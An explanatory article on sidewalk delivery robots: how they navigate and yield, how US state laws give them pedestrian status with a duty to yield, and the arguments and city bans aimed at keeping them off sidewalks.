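# Right-of-way rules for delivery robots and other machines on sidewalks

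## Delivery robots, sidewalks and what right of way means

A delivery robot is a small, mostly self-driving wheeled machine that carries food, groceries or parcels along sidewalks (pavements, in Britain) and over crosswalks. The customer meets it outside and unlocks the lid with a phone. Most US state laws on these robots call them personal delivery devices, or PDDs. Thousands now operate in American and European cities, in spaces that people on foot and in wheelchairs used to have largely to themselves. When a robot and a person reach the same piece of sidewalk at the same moment, one of them has to yield by slowing, stopping or moving aside so that the other can go first. Legislatures, city councils, disability advocates and robot companies disagree about what the rule should be, who should write it, and whether the robots follow it in practice.

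### The machines and how they drive

The typical sidewalk robot is about as wide as a person. *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, a Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center briefing for US transport planners, describes robots that are roughly 2 feet (0.6 m) wide and 2 to 3½ feet tall. They weigh 50 to 200 pounds (23 to 90 kg) empty and can carry another 20 to 100 pounds of cargo. At the top of those ranges, a full robot weighs 300 pounds, more than a moped. Most travel at walking pace, between 1.5 and 3.5 miles per hour.

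Those figures come from work up to 2021, and newer robots are faster. Serve Robotics lists a top speed of 11 miles per hour (18 km/h) for its third-generation robot in its annual report for 2025. Its rival Coco Robotics launched a model in February 2026 that reaches 13 miles per hour on streets and in bike lanes but goes much slower on sidewalks (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*). Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, dislikes the term "sidewalk robot". In an interview with Asplund, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, he compared the machine to a bike courier, who uses the road, the shoulder or the sidewalk depending on local law.

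The robots navigate using satellite positioning, motion sensors, cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, though not every model has all of these. The Robot Report lists lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors for the robots of Avride, a Texas company. Designers combine sensors because each type has blind spots. For example, a laser can miss the glass wall of a bus shelter because light passes through it, but an ultrasonic sensor can detect the wall because sound bounces off it.

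A delivery robot plans both its route through the city and its next few metres, and the short-range plan determines who goes first. For the route, Rash described a live map, updated by Coco's own fleet, that records how crowded each stretch of sidewalk gets at each hour and where a parked car, a snowbank or a construction site blocks the way. For the short-range plan, Serve's annual report describes software that identifies sidewalk surfaces, doorways, traffic signals, pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data and predicts where each moving thing is heading.

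From there the usual method in robotics runs roughly like this. Suppose a man is walking towards the robot, 10 metres off. The software estimates his speed and direction and extends them a few seconds forward. It generates many short candidate paths for the robot, discards those that come too close to where he is likely to be, and scores the rest for progress and smoothness. The robot drives the first fraction of a second of the best path, and then the whole calculation runs again on fresh sensor data. If the man drifts to one side, the forecast shifts and the path bends the other way. If no candidate survives, the robot stops. (In a dense crowd it may discard every path over and over and never get moving, which roboticists call the freezing problem.)

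How readily a robot yields therefore depends largely on a few settings: the margin it keeps around a person, how far ahead it forecasts, and the penalty for lost time. An operator, the company that runs the robots and is legally responsible for them, can change such settings across a fleet with a software update. Serve made a similar change after crashes at bus shelters. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* that the robots now slow down near bus shelters.

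Serve's robots also have simpler safeguards beneath the planning software. They brake automatically before a collision, even if that means overriding a human who has taken control, and a mechanical brake stops them if the power or the computer fails.

### When a human takes over

Every large operator employs remote supervisors, who watch the robots over a video link and can take control. Operators differ in how much of the driving their supervisors do.

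Serve's robots mostly drive themselves. Supervisors help at some street crossings and when a robot cannot find a way through, and one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. Starship Technologies, an Estonian-founded company with the largest fleet, has robots that make more than 125,000 road crossings a day without active human supervision, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*.

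Coco, by contrast, started with remote control. dot.LA's *LA's Coco Robotics Hopes To Stand Out With Its Pink Delivery Robots* described an early fleet of 50-pound machines steered by human pilots from far away. According to the trade outlet Food On Demand, remote control let the company put robots on the street during the pandemic without years of research first, and a human could handle the crowded sidewalks of Hollywood and Venice Beach. Coco then gradually added self-driving software. Coco Robotics (2026) presented its new model as the shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy", so the contrast between the companies is fading.

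Whether a person or software steers the robot still matters for right of way. A person who steers throughout sees the pedestrian coming and can show ordinary courtesy. When software steers and one supervisor covers many robots, the supervisor will often look at a robot only after it has got stuck, when the encounter has already gone wrong. Outsiders have trouble telling which arrangement a company uses. Rash suspected that most companies with self-driving vehicles still had one person watching each vehicle at all times, but that was a guess about his competitors.

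The same interview shows why companies want fewer humans and faster robots. Remote operators account for most of Coco's cost per extra trip, and Rash wanted one person to handle ten robots. That works only if the robots seldom need help, because one stalled robot that holds up the supervisor can delay all the other orders, and hot food has a delivery window of 15 or 20 minutes. Waiting for pedestrians uses up some of that time, so a company that tells its robots to yield generously will deliver more meals late.

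Passers-by also provide some of the help, because a robot has no hand to press a crosswalk button. Fisher (2026), in *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*, followed a Serve robot in Glendale, California, that displayed the message "Push crosswalk button for me?" and waited for somebody to do it.

### How many there are

Published fleet sizes come from the operators and don't separate the robots they own from the robots in use. Starship Technologies (2026), the largest operator by its own count, reported more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries in June 2026. It also announced that it would leave US university campuses, where it had operated since 2018, and move over 1,200 robots from them to grocery delivery in European and American cities. Its chief executive called campuses "closed, controlled environments". City sidewalks are neither,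 so the robots should meet many more people who have never seen one before.

Serve had about 2,050 robots in 44 cities across 14 states at the end of March 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). In May, however, Kashani gave a count of 20 cities in six metropolitan areas (Miami Herald, *Los Angeles neighborhoods see influx of 500 delivery bots*). The larger count may include hospitals, since Serve bought a maker of indoor hospital robots in January. More than 500 of the sidewalk robots were in Los Angeles, in 40 neighborhoods, up from two in 2023.

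The size of the deployed fleet is a poor guide to how many robots a pedestrian might meet. In its second-quarter results, Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 robots made deliveries each day, including hospital robots. That is fewer than four in ten of the robots it had deployed.

Plans are an even worse guide. Rash put Coco's fleet at around 1,000. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery bots can now bring you groceries in these L.A. neighborhoods* reported that Coco had hundreds of robots in Los Angeles and planned to deploy 10,000 more across the country in 2026. By February, the company's target was "thousands" worldwide by the end of the year, and when it expanded in Washington, D.C., Plant Automation Technology still described it as "scaling toward thousands". Food On Demand reported that Avride had 500 robots in late May 2026, when it opened in Arlington,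 Virginia. By November, Avride was active in 30 US markets.

The latest counts for the four companies total roughly 6,500 robots. If Serve's ratio holds for the other companies, perhaps half of those robots or fewer are at work on an ordinary day. They are far outnumbered by cars and bicycles, but they cluster around restaurants and shops, where the sidewalks are busiest.

### Other machines on the same sidewalk

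Other kinds of robots also operate on sidewalks and in other pedestrian areas. Security firms run patrol robots such as Knightscope's K5, an upright machine that circles car parks and plazas while recording video. Cleaning robots sweep and scrub paved areas. Survey robots record broken paving and measure the slope of curb ramps, which let wheelchairs pass between sidewalk and road. Carrier robots, such as Piaggio's two-wheeled gita, follow their owners and carry their belongings. Walking robots are rarer. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center cites Digit, a legged machine that Ford tested for parcel delivery, and notes that legged robots can climb stairs but tend to be slower than wheeled ones.

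A rule about who yields that covers only PDDs leaves out other sidewalk robots. The center defines a PDD as a device designed to transport cargo, so a patrol or cleaning robot of the same size and speed does not qualify, even though it obstructs a pedestrian in a narrow spot just as much.

### Three meanings of "right of way"

People in this debate use one phrase for three different things, and they sometimes talk past each other as a result.

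Most people understand "right of way" as legal priority, meaning that the law entitles one party to go first when two want the same space. Most US states that regulate delivery robots require them to yield to everyone else. Many also give them the rights and duties of a pedestrian, though the wording varies by statute. The two rules can work together. On a crosswalk, a driver may have to stop for a robot as they would for a pedestrian, while the robot must still yield to a person walking beside it.

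The second sense of right of way is custom. Traffic law determines who goes first when drivers and pedestrians meet at a crossing, but seldom when two people meet on a sidewalk. People there rely on yielding conventions, which are unwritten local habits about who gives way and on which side to pass. A group falls into single file, for example, or a man steps into a doorway to let a stroller by. A robot can obey the law and still break these conventions. If it stops in the middle of a stream of walkers, it has legally yielded, but everyone has to walk around it.

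City documents use "right-of-way" in a third sense, to mean the publicly controlled strip of land that holds the roadway, the curb and the sidewalk. A permit to operate in the public right-of-way allows a company to put its robots on that land, but it does not by itself determine whether a robot or a pedestrian goes first when they meet.

### Why width decides when priority matters

Right of way matters mainly where a sidewalk is too narrow for a robot and a pedestrian to pass each other.

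A wheelchair user and a typical delivery robot need the full width of a 1.5 m (5-foot) sidewalk to pass each other. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center gives a wheelchair user's minimum corridor as 0.9 m (3 feet), and the robot takes up 0.6 m, which leaves no clearance. The chair itself is usually somewhat narrower than its corridor, so a careful wheelchair user might get past, but only if both keep a straight line and the robot stays at the very edge. Some states allow robots up to 0.8 m (32 inches) wide, which raises the total to about 1.7 m, more than the width of the sidewalk.

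Many sidewalks are narrower than this example. The US Access Board's 2023 guidelines for public streets set the minimum clear width at 4 feet (1.2 m), with a 5-foot-square passing space at least every 200 feet where the path is less than 5 feet wide. On a sidewalk built to that minimum, a wheelchair and a standard robot would need another foot of width to pass each other, so they can pass only at the passing spaces. Trees, posts, signs, mailboxes and uncleared snow narrow the path further. The center suggests 6 to 8 feet of passable width where robots share the path. On a 6-foot path, a wheelchair user has 4 feet of width beside the robot.

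A robot can stop without yielding. On a 1.5 m sidewalk, a stopped robot still takes up 0.6 m of the width. To let the wheelchair through comfortably, it has to back up to a wider place, turn into a driveway or leave the sidewalk, and a rule that only requires it to "yield" does not specify which. Two people on foot would work this out by glancing at each other and stepping slightly aside.

### Four views

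There are four competing views on who should have right of way when robots use sidewalks. The first is that a robot should be treated as a pedestrian who must always yield, which is close to what most US state laws on PDDs already do. The second is that machines should be kept off sidewalks entirely. The third is that each city should decide, licensing robots on its own terms, and the fourth is that there should be a single national rule or technical standard. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether robots yield in practice, what happens when they meet disabled pedestrians, and how much injury and obstruction they cause. The rest is about feasibility: whether a robot that always yields can still get anywhere, whether software can learn local customs, and whether anyone can enforce a rule against a machine with no driver on board.

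## The view that robots should be treated as pedestrians who must yield

Most US states that have passed laws on delivery robots give the robots the legal status of pedestrians but require them to yield to human pedestrians. Virginia, Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida passed the first four of these laws in 2017, as Quartz's *Four US states already legalized delivery robots* reported. By September 2021, 21 states had such laws, according to Planetizen's *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (2021). The latest reliable figure, from Smart Cities Dive, is at least 23 states at the end of 2022, when no state banned the robots outright. That count rests partly on Clamann, Podsiad and Cover's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker* (2021), last updated in May 2023, so the number may well be higher now.

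### The case for the rule

A 100-pound robot moving at 4 miles per hour is a small hazard compared with the car it might replace. A 3,500-pound car moving at 25 miles per hour has more than a thousand times as much kinetic energy. Supporters therefore see little point in regulating the robot as a motor vehicle, and consider the pedestrian the closest existing legal category.

They also expect wider benefits. MnDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2021), a white paper from Minnesota's transportation department, lists faster and cheaper delivery, service to more neighborhoods and lower greenhouse gas emissions. It also recommends assessing whether the robots actually reduce emissions. That caution is fair, because a robot doesn't save a car trip if the meal would otherwise have come by bicycle, as it might in a dense neighborhood.

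Operators care just as much about uniform rules. Ritukar Vijay, chief executive of the robot company Ottonomy, told Smart Cities Dive that it would be a "nightmare to get all the states on the same page". Rules that varied by city would make the problem worse, since the speed limit might change during a delivery when a robot crossed from one suburb into the next.

Georgia revised its law in 2026 along these lines. The sponsor, state representative Todd Jones, told WSB-TV that he wanted to balance "convenience for all Georgians" with safety. The Georgia Restaurant Association also backed him, and in its *GRA State of the Session* (2026) it welcomed faster crossings because food would reach customers sooner.

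The rule also appeals to people on foot because it puts the whole burden on the machine. They keep the priority they already had without having to learn anything new.

Many of these laws, however, allow heavy, fast machines, which weakens the argument from lightness. Pennsylvania allows a 500-pound robot to travel at 12 miles per hour on a sidewalk, where it has 45 times the kinetic energy of a 100-pound robot at 4 miles per hour. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh called the speed "extremely fast" in Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

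Statewide permission is also not enough to put robots on the street. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company Kiwibot tried deliveries in a Pittsburgh neighborhood in late 2021, a year after Pennsylvania's law passed. Cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees stopped its robots, and it gave up on the neighborhood after four deliveries to customers and 972 simulated ones.

### The standard clause, phrase by phrase

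The wording in Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024) is typical. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* repeats it almost word for word.

The clause opens by giving a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstances". The rights matter mainly because without them drivers would have no clear duty to stop for a robot in a crosswalk. The duties are the ordinary ones, such as waiting for the signal. "Under the same circumstances" ties the status to the robot's location, which is restricted in Florida because a robot may enter the roadway only at a crosswalk.

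One exception is that the robot must not "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic". The word "unreasonably" allows some interference, which is unavoidable because any object on a sidewalk makes people steer around it a little. The phrase covers cases where no collision is imminent, such as when a robot has stalled across a doorway.

Last, the robot "must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians". Ordinary pedestrians owe each other no such general duty, so this rule gives the robot lower priority than them. Florida's section doesn't define yielding, but Kentucky's traffic code defines right-of-way as one party's right to proceed before another when the two are approaching in a way that risks a collision unless one gives way. Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026) reproduces that definition. If other states read the term similarly, the duty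 to yield is a duty to avoid collisions. A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow path has arguably yielded, and a wheelchair user who can't get past it has to rely on the vaguer phrase about interference.

Small changes of wording can weaken the duty. Under Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*, a robot must "yield the right-of-way to, or otherwise not unreasonably interfere with, pedestrians". Because of the "or", an operator could argue that a robot complies if it merely avoids unreasonable interference. The same section is stricter with cyclists on the sidewalk, who must yield, with no alternative, and give an audible signal before they pass. Kentucky's 2026 bill, as introduced, went further than Virginia's law by omitting the duty to yield and banning only unreasonable interference.

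### At a crosswalk

Under the clause, people go before robots and robots go before cars. Legislatures have given robots priority over cars in different ways. Florida and Virginia rely on the general grant of pedestrian rights. Wisconsin Legislature's *AB191* (2017) inserts "personal delivery device" beside "pedestrian" in a series of traffic rules. Washington did this in at least one rule, and City of Mercer Island's *Emerging from alley, driveway, or building* requires drivers to yield to "any pedestrian or personal delivery device". Pennsylvania's Act 106 amended the definition of "pedestrian" in the vehicle code, according to Pennsylvania Bureau of Motor Vehicles' *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021).

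Suppose a delivery robot in Virginia enters a marked crosswalk on a two-lane street that is 40 feet wide and has no traffic light. At 4 miles per hour, it needs about seven seconds to cross. The Code of Virginia section *Drivers to stop for pedestrians; installation of certain signs; penalties* requires a driver to stop for a pedestrian who is in the driver's lane or approaching it from the next lane, and to wait until the pedestrian has passed. Because the robot has a pedestrian's rights, a driver in the far lane must stop as soon as the robot is in the near lane and heading across.

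Now a woman with a stroller starts down the curb ramp on the far side. The ramp has room for only one of them, so the robot must wait in the road until she comes down. The driver must also wait, because the robot hasn't cleared the lane. If three more people follow her, the robot and the driver must wait for them too. The order of priority is clear, but yielding to people on the sidewalk keeps the robot in the roadway and holds up traffic. The arrangement also depends on the driver seeing a low machine and knowing that the law protects it.

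PRIA's *SB 1625* (2026), a summary of Tennessee's new law, reports that a robot may use a crosswalk only if it can yield to pedestrians and to turning traffic. A person crossing on the walk signal normally goes before a turning car, so on this reading a robot in Tennessee ranks below both pedestrians and turning cars.

Georgia requires robots to move through crosswalks at 3.5 feet per second or faster, the walking pace that US engineers use to time pedestrian signals. The rule makes sense for a robot with a clear path, but it has no exception for stopping, so a robot that stops halfway to let somebody pass, as its duty to yield requires, breaks the speed rule.

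### Limits, warning sounds and local powers

Weight and speed limits have mostly risen. Virginia raised its weight limit from 50 pounds to 500 in 2020, according to VPAP's *SB758* (2020). Florida started with an 80-pound limit and then let its transportation department set the limit, in wording from the Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment* (2021). Pennsylvania is among the most permissive states, with a limit of 500 pounds without cargo, according to Best Lawyers, and 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas, according to Counsel Stack. Washington is at the stricter end. The Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2023) defines the device as weighing under 120 pounds and going no faster than 6 miles per hour.

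Georgia's original law, quoted in Justia's *Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach* (2022), had an unusual requirement that a robot make a sound when "approaching and within six feet of" a vehicle, a person on foot or someone in a wheelchair. Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986* (2026) changed "approaching" to "in motion", so a robot moving alongside or away from somebody must now make the sound too. The governor signed the bill on May 11, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 986* (2026).

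The same bill raised the sidewalk limit from 4 to 7 miles per hour, which gives people less time to react to the warning. At 4 miles per hour a robot covers six feet in one second. At 7 it takes 0.6 seconds, and less if the person is walking towards it. The rule doesn't specify the kind of sound or how loud it should be. On a busy sidewalk, where somebody is nearly always within six feet, the robot would have to make the sound almost continuously, and people tend to stop noticing a constant noise.

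States differ most in how much they leave to cities. Preemption, in which state law stops local governments from making or keeping their own rules, ranges from almost none to almost total in these statutes. Washington preempts very little, since robots there must follow every local ordinance. Auburn, for example, keeps robots off sidewalks less than five feet wide and out of school zones while children are present. Florida lets local governments regulate for safe operation, according to the 2017 text from the Florida House of Representatives, and Miami-Dade County has proposed its own rules.

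A Pennsylvania municipality may prohibit robots on a road or in a pedestrian area if it finds that they would be a hazard there, as Justia's *Local regulation* (2020) shows. It must consult the operator first, and it can't write its own general rules on speed or yielding. This power is easy to miss in descriptions of the law. Boerer complained in Pittsburgh City Paper that the law allowed "no local municipal input", and Pittsburgh's mobility director, Karina Ricks, spoke of "general local preemption".

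Georgia leaves cities less control over robots. The Senate's version of the original law, Georgia General Assembly's *HB 1009* (2022), lets cities restrict robots at night and keep them away from schools, hospitals, stadiums and government buildings. Cities may also regulate robots within a small designated area, but only with rules no more restrictive than the state's, so they have little reason to do so. West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* forbids any local rule inconsistent with the state's, including limits on hours or zones.

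In 2026 legislatures pulled in different directions:

- **Tennessee:** The original bill would have removed the power of local governments to ban robots. According to LegiList's *SB 1625* (2026), a Senate amendment restored it, and CTAS's *2026 Index of Acts* (2026) confirms that cities may regulate or prohibit the devices for public safety from July 1.
- **Louisiana:** Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026) replaced the local power to prohibit robots with a power to regulate them.
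- **Florida:** A transportation bill would have barred local operating fees and limits on advertising on robots, according to the analysis in Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1220*. It died in March, as the Florida Senate (2026) recorded.
- **Kentucky:** The bill introduced in February would have barred local governments from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on the robots.

The table compares eight states. Robots must also yield to cyclists in Pennsylvania, according to the Commonwealth's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, and Northwest News Network reported the same for Washington. Virginia's speed limit comes from *Personal delivery devices* in the Code of Virginia.

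| State and law | Weight limit, empty | Sidewalk speed limit | Robot yields to | What cities may decide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (2017, revised 2020) | 500 lb | 10 mph | Pedestrians, with the "or otherwise" alternative | May ban robots on designated sidewalks, with signs | Code of Virginia; VPAP |
| Florida (2017, since revised) | Set by the transportation department | 10 mph | Pedestrians | May regulate for safe operation | Florida Statutes; Florida Senate |
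| Washington (2019) | Under 120 lb | 6 mph | Pedestrians and cyclists | Robots must obey all local ordinances | Washington State Legislature |
| Pennsylvania (2020) | 500 lb | 12 mph | Pedestrians and cyclists | May prohibit where they find a hazard | Best Lawyers; Justia |
| Georgia (2022, revised 2026) | 500 lb | 7 mph | Pedestrians and wheelchair users; must make a sound within 6 feet | Night hours and a few sensitive places | Georgia General Assembly |
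| New Hampshire (2022) | 80 lb | 10 mph | Pedestrians | May reasonably restrict, may not ban | New Hampshire General Court; Smart Cities Dive |
| West Virginia (current code) | Not in the operating rules | 12 mph | Pedestrians | Nothing inconsistent with state law | West Virginia Code |
| Tennessee (revised 2026) | None in the definition | 10 mph | All other traffic, including pedestrians | May regulate or prohibit for public safety | LegiList; CTAS |

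### Who wrote the laws

Companies that wanted to run the robots had a large part in writing these statutes. Starship worked with lawmakers on the early bills in Virginia, Idaho and Wisconsin, according to Smart Cities Dive. Quartz reported that the early weight limits suited Starship, whose robots weighed about 45 pounds, and shut out its competitor Marble, whose robots weighed more than 80. When Washington's governor signed that state's law in 2019, a Starship robot brought the bill into his office.

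Amazon and FedEx then pushed for laws in 2019 and 2020 to suit their own machines. Carl Hansen, who runs government relations at Coco, told Smart Cities Dive that the differences between states often depend on which company led the campaign for the bill. This helps explain why weight limits cluster around 80 and 500 pounds, which are hard to derive from any study of sidewalk safety. FedEx has since cancelled its robot, but the heavier allowances remain.

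In a 2021 white paper, MnDOT counted nine states with laws specifically authorizing robots on roads, sidewalks and shoulders, and said more bluntly that FedEx and other robot companies had "authored" most of those laws. The department doesn't list which laws it means, and it had raised objections to a FedEx bill the year before. But Hansen's account, which comes from inside the industry, supports the same conclusion.

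The statutes also contain copied text. West Virginia's rules define hazardous materials by citing "RSA 259:40", which refers to New Hampshire's code, the Revised Statutes Annotated. The drafters evidently worked from a New Hampshire text and failed to change the citation.

The duty to yield favors pedestrians more than any other part of these laws, so company drafting doesn't make it a bad rule. The companies' interests show more clearly in the looser weight limits, which allow bigger robots, and in the limits on local power, which can remove a city's veto. The companies don't always win. Kansas governor Laura Kelly vetoed a robot bill in 2022, partly because it left open who would oversee enforcement.

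### Machines that the definitions leave out

Nearly all these laws define the robot by its purpose. Florida's definition covers a device "intended primarily for transporting property", Georgia's covers a vehicle that transports cargo, and Pennsylvania's covers a device made to carry cargo or goods. Florida, New Hampshire and West Virginia also cover "mobile carriers", which follow their owners and carry a load.

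Patrol, cleaning and survey robots carry no cargo, so these statutes don't cover them. They aren't pedestrians either, at least where the law defines a pedestrian as a person. They may not be vehicles, because Wisconsin's bill repeats the state's usual definition of a vehicle as a device by which a person or property "is or may be transported", and a patrol robot arguably transports only itself. The delivery statute doesn't require such a robot to yield, but doesn't permit it to use the sidewalk either. The general duty not to injure people through carelessness still applies, but it helps mostly after somebody has been hurt.

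Delivery robots can also fall outside the definitions. The Wisconsin bill covers only devices "capable of a maximum speed of 10 miles per hour or less". The newest robots from Coco and Serve can go faster, so that wording would exclude them even if they drove slowly on the sidewalk. Tennessee's old definition had a similar problem, since it covered devices that operate primarily on sidewalks and crosswalks. The state's 2026 law adds bicycle lanes, road shoulders and parking lots.

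A definition based on a machine's size, speed and where it travels would also cover patrol and cleaning robots. A legislature would then have to decide whether a security company's camera-equipped robot should have a pedestrian's rights, which is a harder question than whether a food delivery robot should.

### Are "yield" and "unreasonably" too vague?

Critics can fairly object that "yield" and "unreasonable" are undefined. This leaves unclear how close a robot may come before it has to yield, whether it must back up, and how long it may block a ramp before the interference becomes unreasonable. MnDOT found in 2021 that the robots had no consistent way to yield to pedestrians, cyclists or wheelchair users, and few could move off the walkway to make room.

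Supporters reply that traffic law has always relied on open-ended standards. Wisconsin forbids pedestrians to step suddenly into the path of a car that is too close to yield easily, without specifying a distance. Drivers, police officers and juries judge what is too close from the circumstances. A fixed distance would also work badly on sidewalks, because a two-foot gap that feels generous in a crowd feels rude when the sidewalk is empty. An open-ended standard also keeps working when the machines change.

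That reply works better for people than for robots. A driver applies "yield" with judgment that other road users largely share, and courts have settled the difficult situations over decades of crashes. A robot's software needs exact margins and waiting times, and if the law doesn't supply them, the operator chooses them.

Tennessee's 2026 law exempts robots from pedestrian duties that would place "an unreasonable burden" on their operation, a vague standard that favors the operator. Louisiana's law has a similar exemption. Tennessee imposes the duty to yield separately, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it. Kentucky's bill has the exemption but no separate duty to yield.

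The vagueness does most harm on narrow sidewalks. A legislature could fix much of the problem by setting a minimum width, but it would need to draft the rule carefully. The Senate's version of Georgia's 2022 law allows robots on sidewalks "where a 48 inch clear path is maintained" for people with disabilities. If the 48 inches must remain beside the robot, a two-foot-wide machine needs a six-foot sidewalk. If the sidewalk itself only has to be 48 inches wide, the same machine leaves a wheelchair user two feet, which is too little to get through. Auburn's five-foot minimum is easier to apply because anyone can check it with a tape measure, though it is barely wide enough for a wheelchair to pass a robot.

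## The view that sidewalks should be for people only

A duty to yield does little to help a wheelchair user when the sidewalk is too narrow for her to get past the robot. Some campaigners and city councillors conclude that robots shouldn't be on sidewalks at all. Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for walking, makes this case at length in *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal framework* (2026), a letter to the British transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, dated June 26. The charity used the letter to launch a campaign called Pavement Overload.

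In the letter, Living Streets asked the government to consider dropping delivery robots from its planned legislation on small electric vehicles. By October, the charity wanted an outright ban and an immediate stop to all robot deliveries while the country debated the issue, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

### Scarce space, unequally lost

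Sidewalks already hold many things besides people, and robots add to them. Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*, a page on the charity's position, mentions parked cars, e-scooters and electric vehicle charging points.

The effect is easy to underestimate, because two obstacles that are harmless separately can block a path together. On a sidewalk 1.8 m (6 feet) wide, a wheelchair user who needs 0.9 m can pass a 0.6 m robot with 0.3 m to spare. She can also pass a 0.6 m bin left at the edge, since 1.2 m remains. But she and the robot can't pass each other beside the bin, because together they need 1.5 m.

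Losing sidewalk space also affects some people more than others. Most adults on foot can step off the curb, but a wheelchair user needs a curb ramp to do the same, and guide dogs learn not to lead their owners into the road. The robot's software also keeps it on the sidewalk, so Living Streets argues that neither the robot nor the person can get out of the other's way. Losing half a metre that most pedestrians could step around can therefore block these people's route. A survey could be accurate in finding that most pedestrians are untroubled and still miss the people the charity is worried about.

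### Private business on public land

Adam Tranter, a trustee of the charity who helped put the campaign together, objects to the "privatisation of public space". In *Our pavements are not for sale*, he compares sidewalk robots to the private car, which cities made room for and have since spent decades and a lot of money trying to restrict. He doesn't oppose all automation, and accepts that self-driving taxis are probably safer per mile than the average driver. He expects Britain to allow them. He thinks campaigners can still stop the sidewalk robots because the robots aren't yet entrenched.

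The complaint is partly about how the companies start operating in an area. According to the letter, Starship opened a robot hub in a Sheffield scout hut without telling residents, ward councillors or planning officers. The council's electoral manager found it by accident while checking access to the building, which is also a polling station. The council then opened a planning investigation.

Bristol City Council said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it had issued "no licences, permits or agreements" for robots and had done no risk assessment. On July 7, Simon Lightwood, answering for the transport department, told Parliament that robots operate "in partnership with the relevant local authority" wherever they currently run, which is hard to reconcile with Bristol's response.

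Living Streets believes that companies launch early on purpose, because a technology is harder to remove once it is on the street. It cites academic research on Starship in California, which found that the company's early presence helped it shape state law. Starship's part in drafting the early American statutes fits that account. But the motive is the charity's inference, and a company might also launch early because no one had prohibited it.

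### The bicycle comparison

Operators say robots cut emissions by replacing cars and vans. Tranter answers that bicycles and e-bikes already make carbon-free deliveries, and that technology companies dislike these bikes because they need human riders. If he is right, the public gives up sidewalk space and gets very little back, so even a small burden on pedestrians is too much.

This argument is persuasive in a dense British city where couriers already ride bicycles, but much weaker in a Californian suburb where they drive. Bicycles can also cause problems on sidewalks, since Living Streets itself counts e-bikes among the new vehicles that affect access to pavements.

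The argument about riders' jobs is really a separate one. It would apply just as well to a robot that never left the road.

### What the British public thinks

In October, Living Streets cited a YouGov poll in which 60 percent of British respondents wanted delivery robots kept off pavements. Asked about pedestrians who are blind or have limited mobility, four in five agreed that the machines could cause them problems. Business Matters pointed out that the charity did not give the poll's sample size or dates.

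If YouGov used an ordinary national sample of 1,000 or more, the margin of error would be about three points, so the majority is probably real. The larger figure is less informative because many people will agree that something *could* cause problems and still want it allowed. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least one in five foresaw problems without saying that the robots should be removed.

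Most of those respondents had probably never encountered a delivery robot, because the charity counted only seven British towns and cities where they were running. A separate poll in Milton Keynes, where robots have operated since 2018, would show whether people who are used to the robots still oppose them.

### Cities that banned or halted the robots

In May 2017, San Francisco supervisor Norman Yee proposed banning autonomous delivery vehicles from the city's streets and sidewalks because he worried they would be obstacles to children, elderly people and disabled people. Darrow (2017), in *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb*, described the robots then in the city as trial machines with human minders close by. It was unclear whether any had hit anyone, so Yee was acting before there was clear evidence of harm. The city later chose limited permits instead of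 a ban, and Living Streets now lists it among the places that allow robots only in pilot programs.

Toronto went further in December 2021, when its council banned "automated micro-utility devices" from sidewalks and bike lanes until a provincial pilot scheme was in place (Carey, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*, 2021). The city's accessibility advisory committee had asked for restrictions. David Lepofsky, who chairs an alliance that campaigns for Ontario's disability access law, called the robots a "serious new disability barrier".

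The machines belonged to Tiny Mile, a local company, and travelled at up to 6 km/h (under 4 miles per hour). Although they were called "automated", human operators steered them from a central office. The committee objected to the machines' presence on the sidewalk, so better software wouldn't have resolved its objection.

Toronto's ban has no end date because it depends on the province. The council planned an "innovation challenge" for 2022 to explore sidewalk robots, and told staff to consult disabled people, manufacturers and the police. Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young write in Policy Options that Tiny Mile had planned to run 200 robots by 2023 but never did, and that Ottawa restricted the robots soon after Toronto. Living Streets was still citing the Toronto ban in 2026.

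Knoxville, Tennessee, banned the robots in 2024, and the state's 2026 law leaves other cities there free to do the same.

Glendale, in Los Angeles County, is a less clear case. Serve launched there in January 2025, and by the following spring some councillors still didn't know how many robots there were or who ran them. One had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. No city ordinance covered the robots, and nothing prohibited them. On March 31, 2026, the council voted 3–2 for a moratorium. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that Serve was moving its Glendale robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles.

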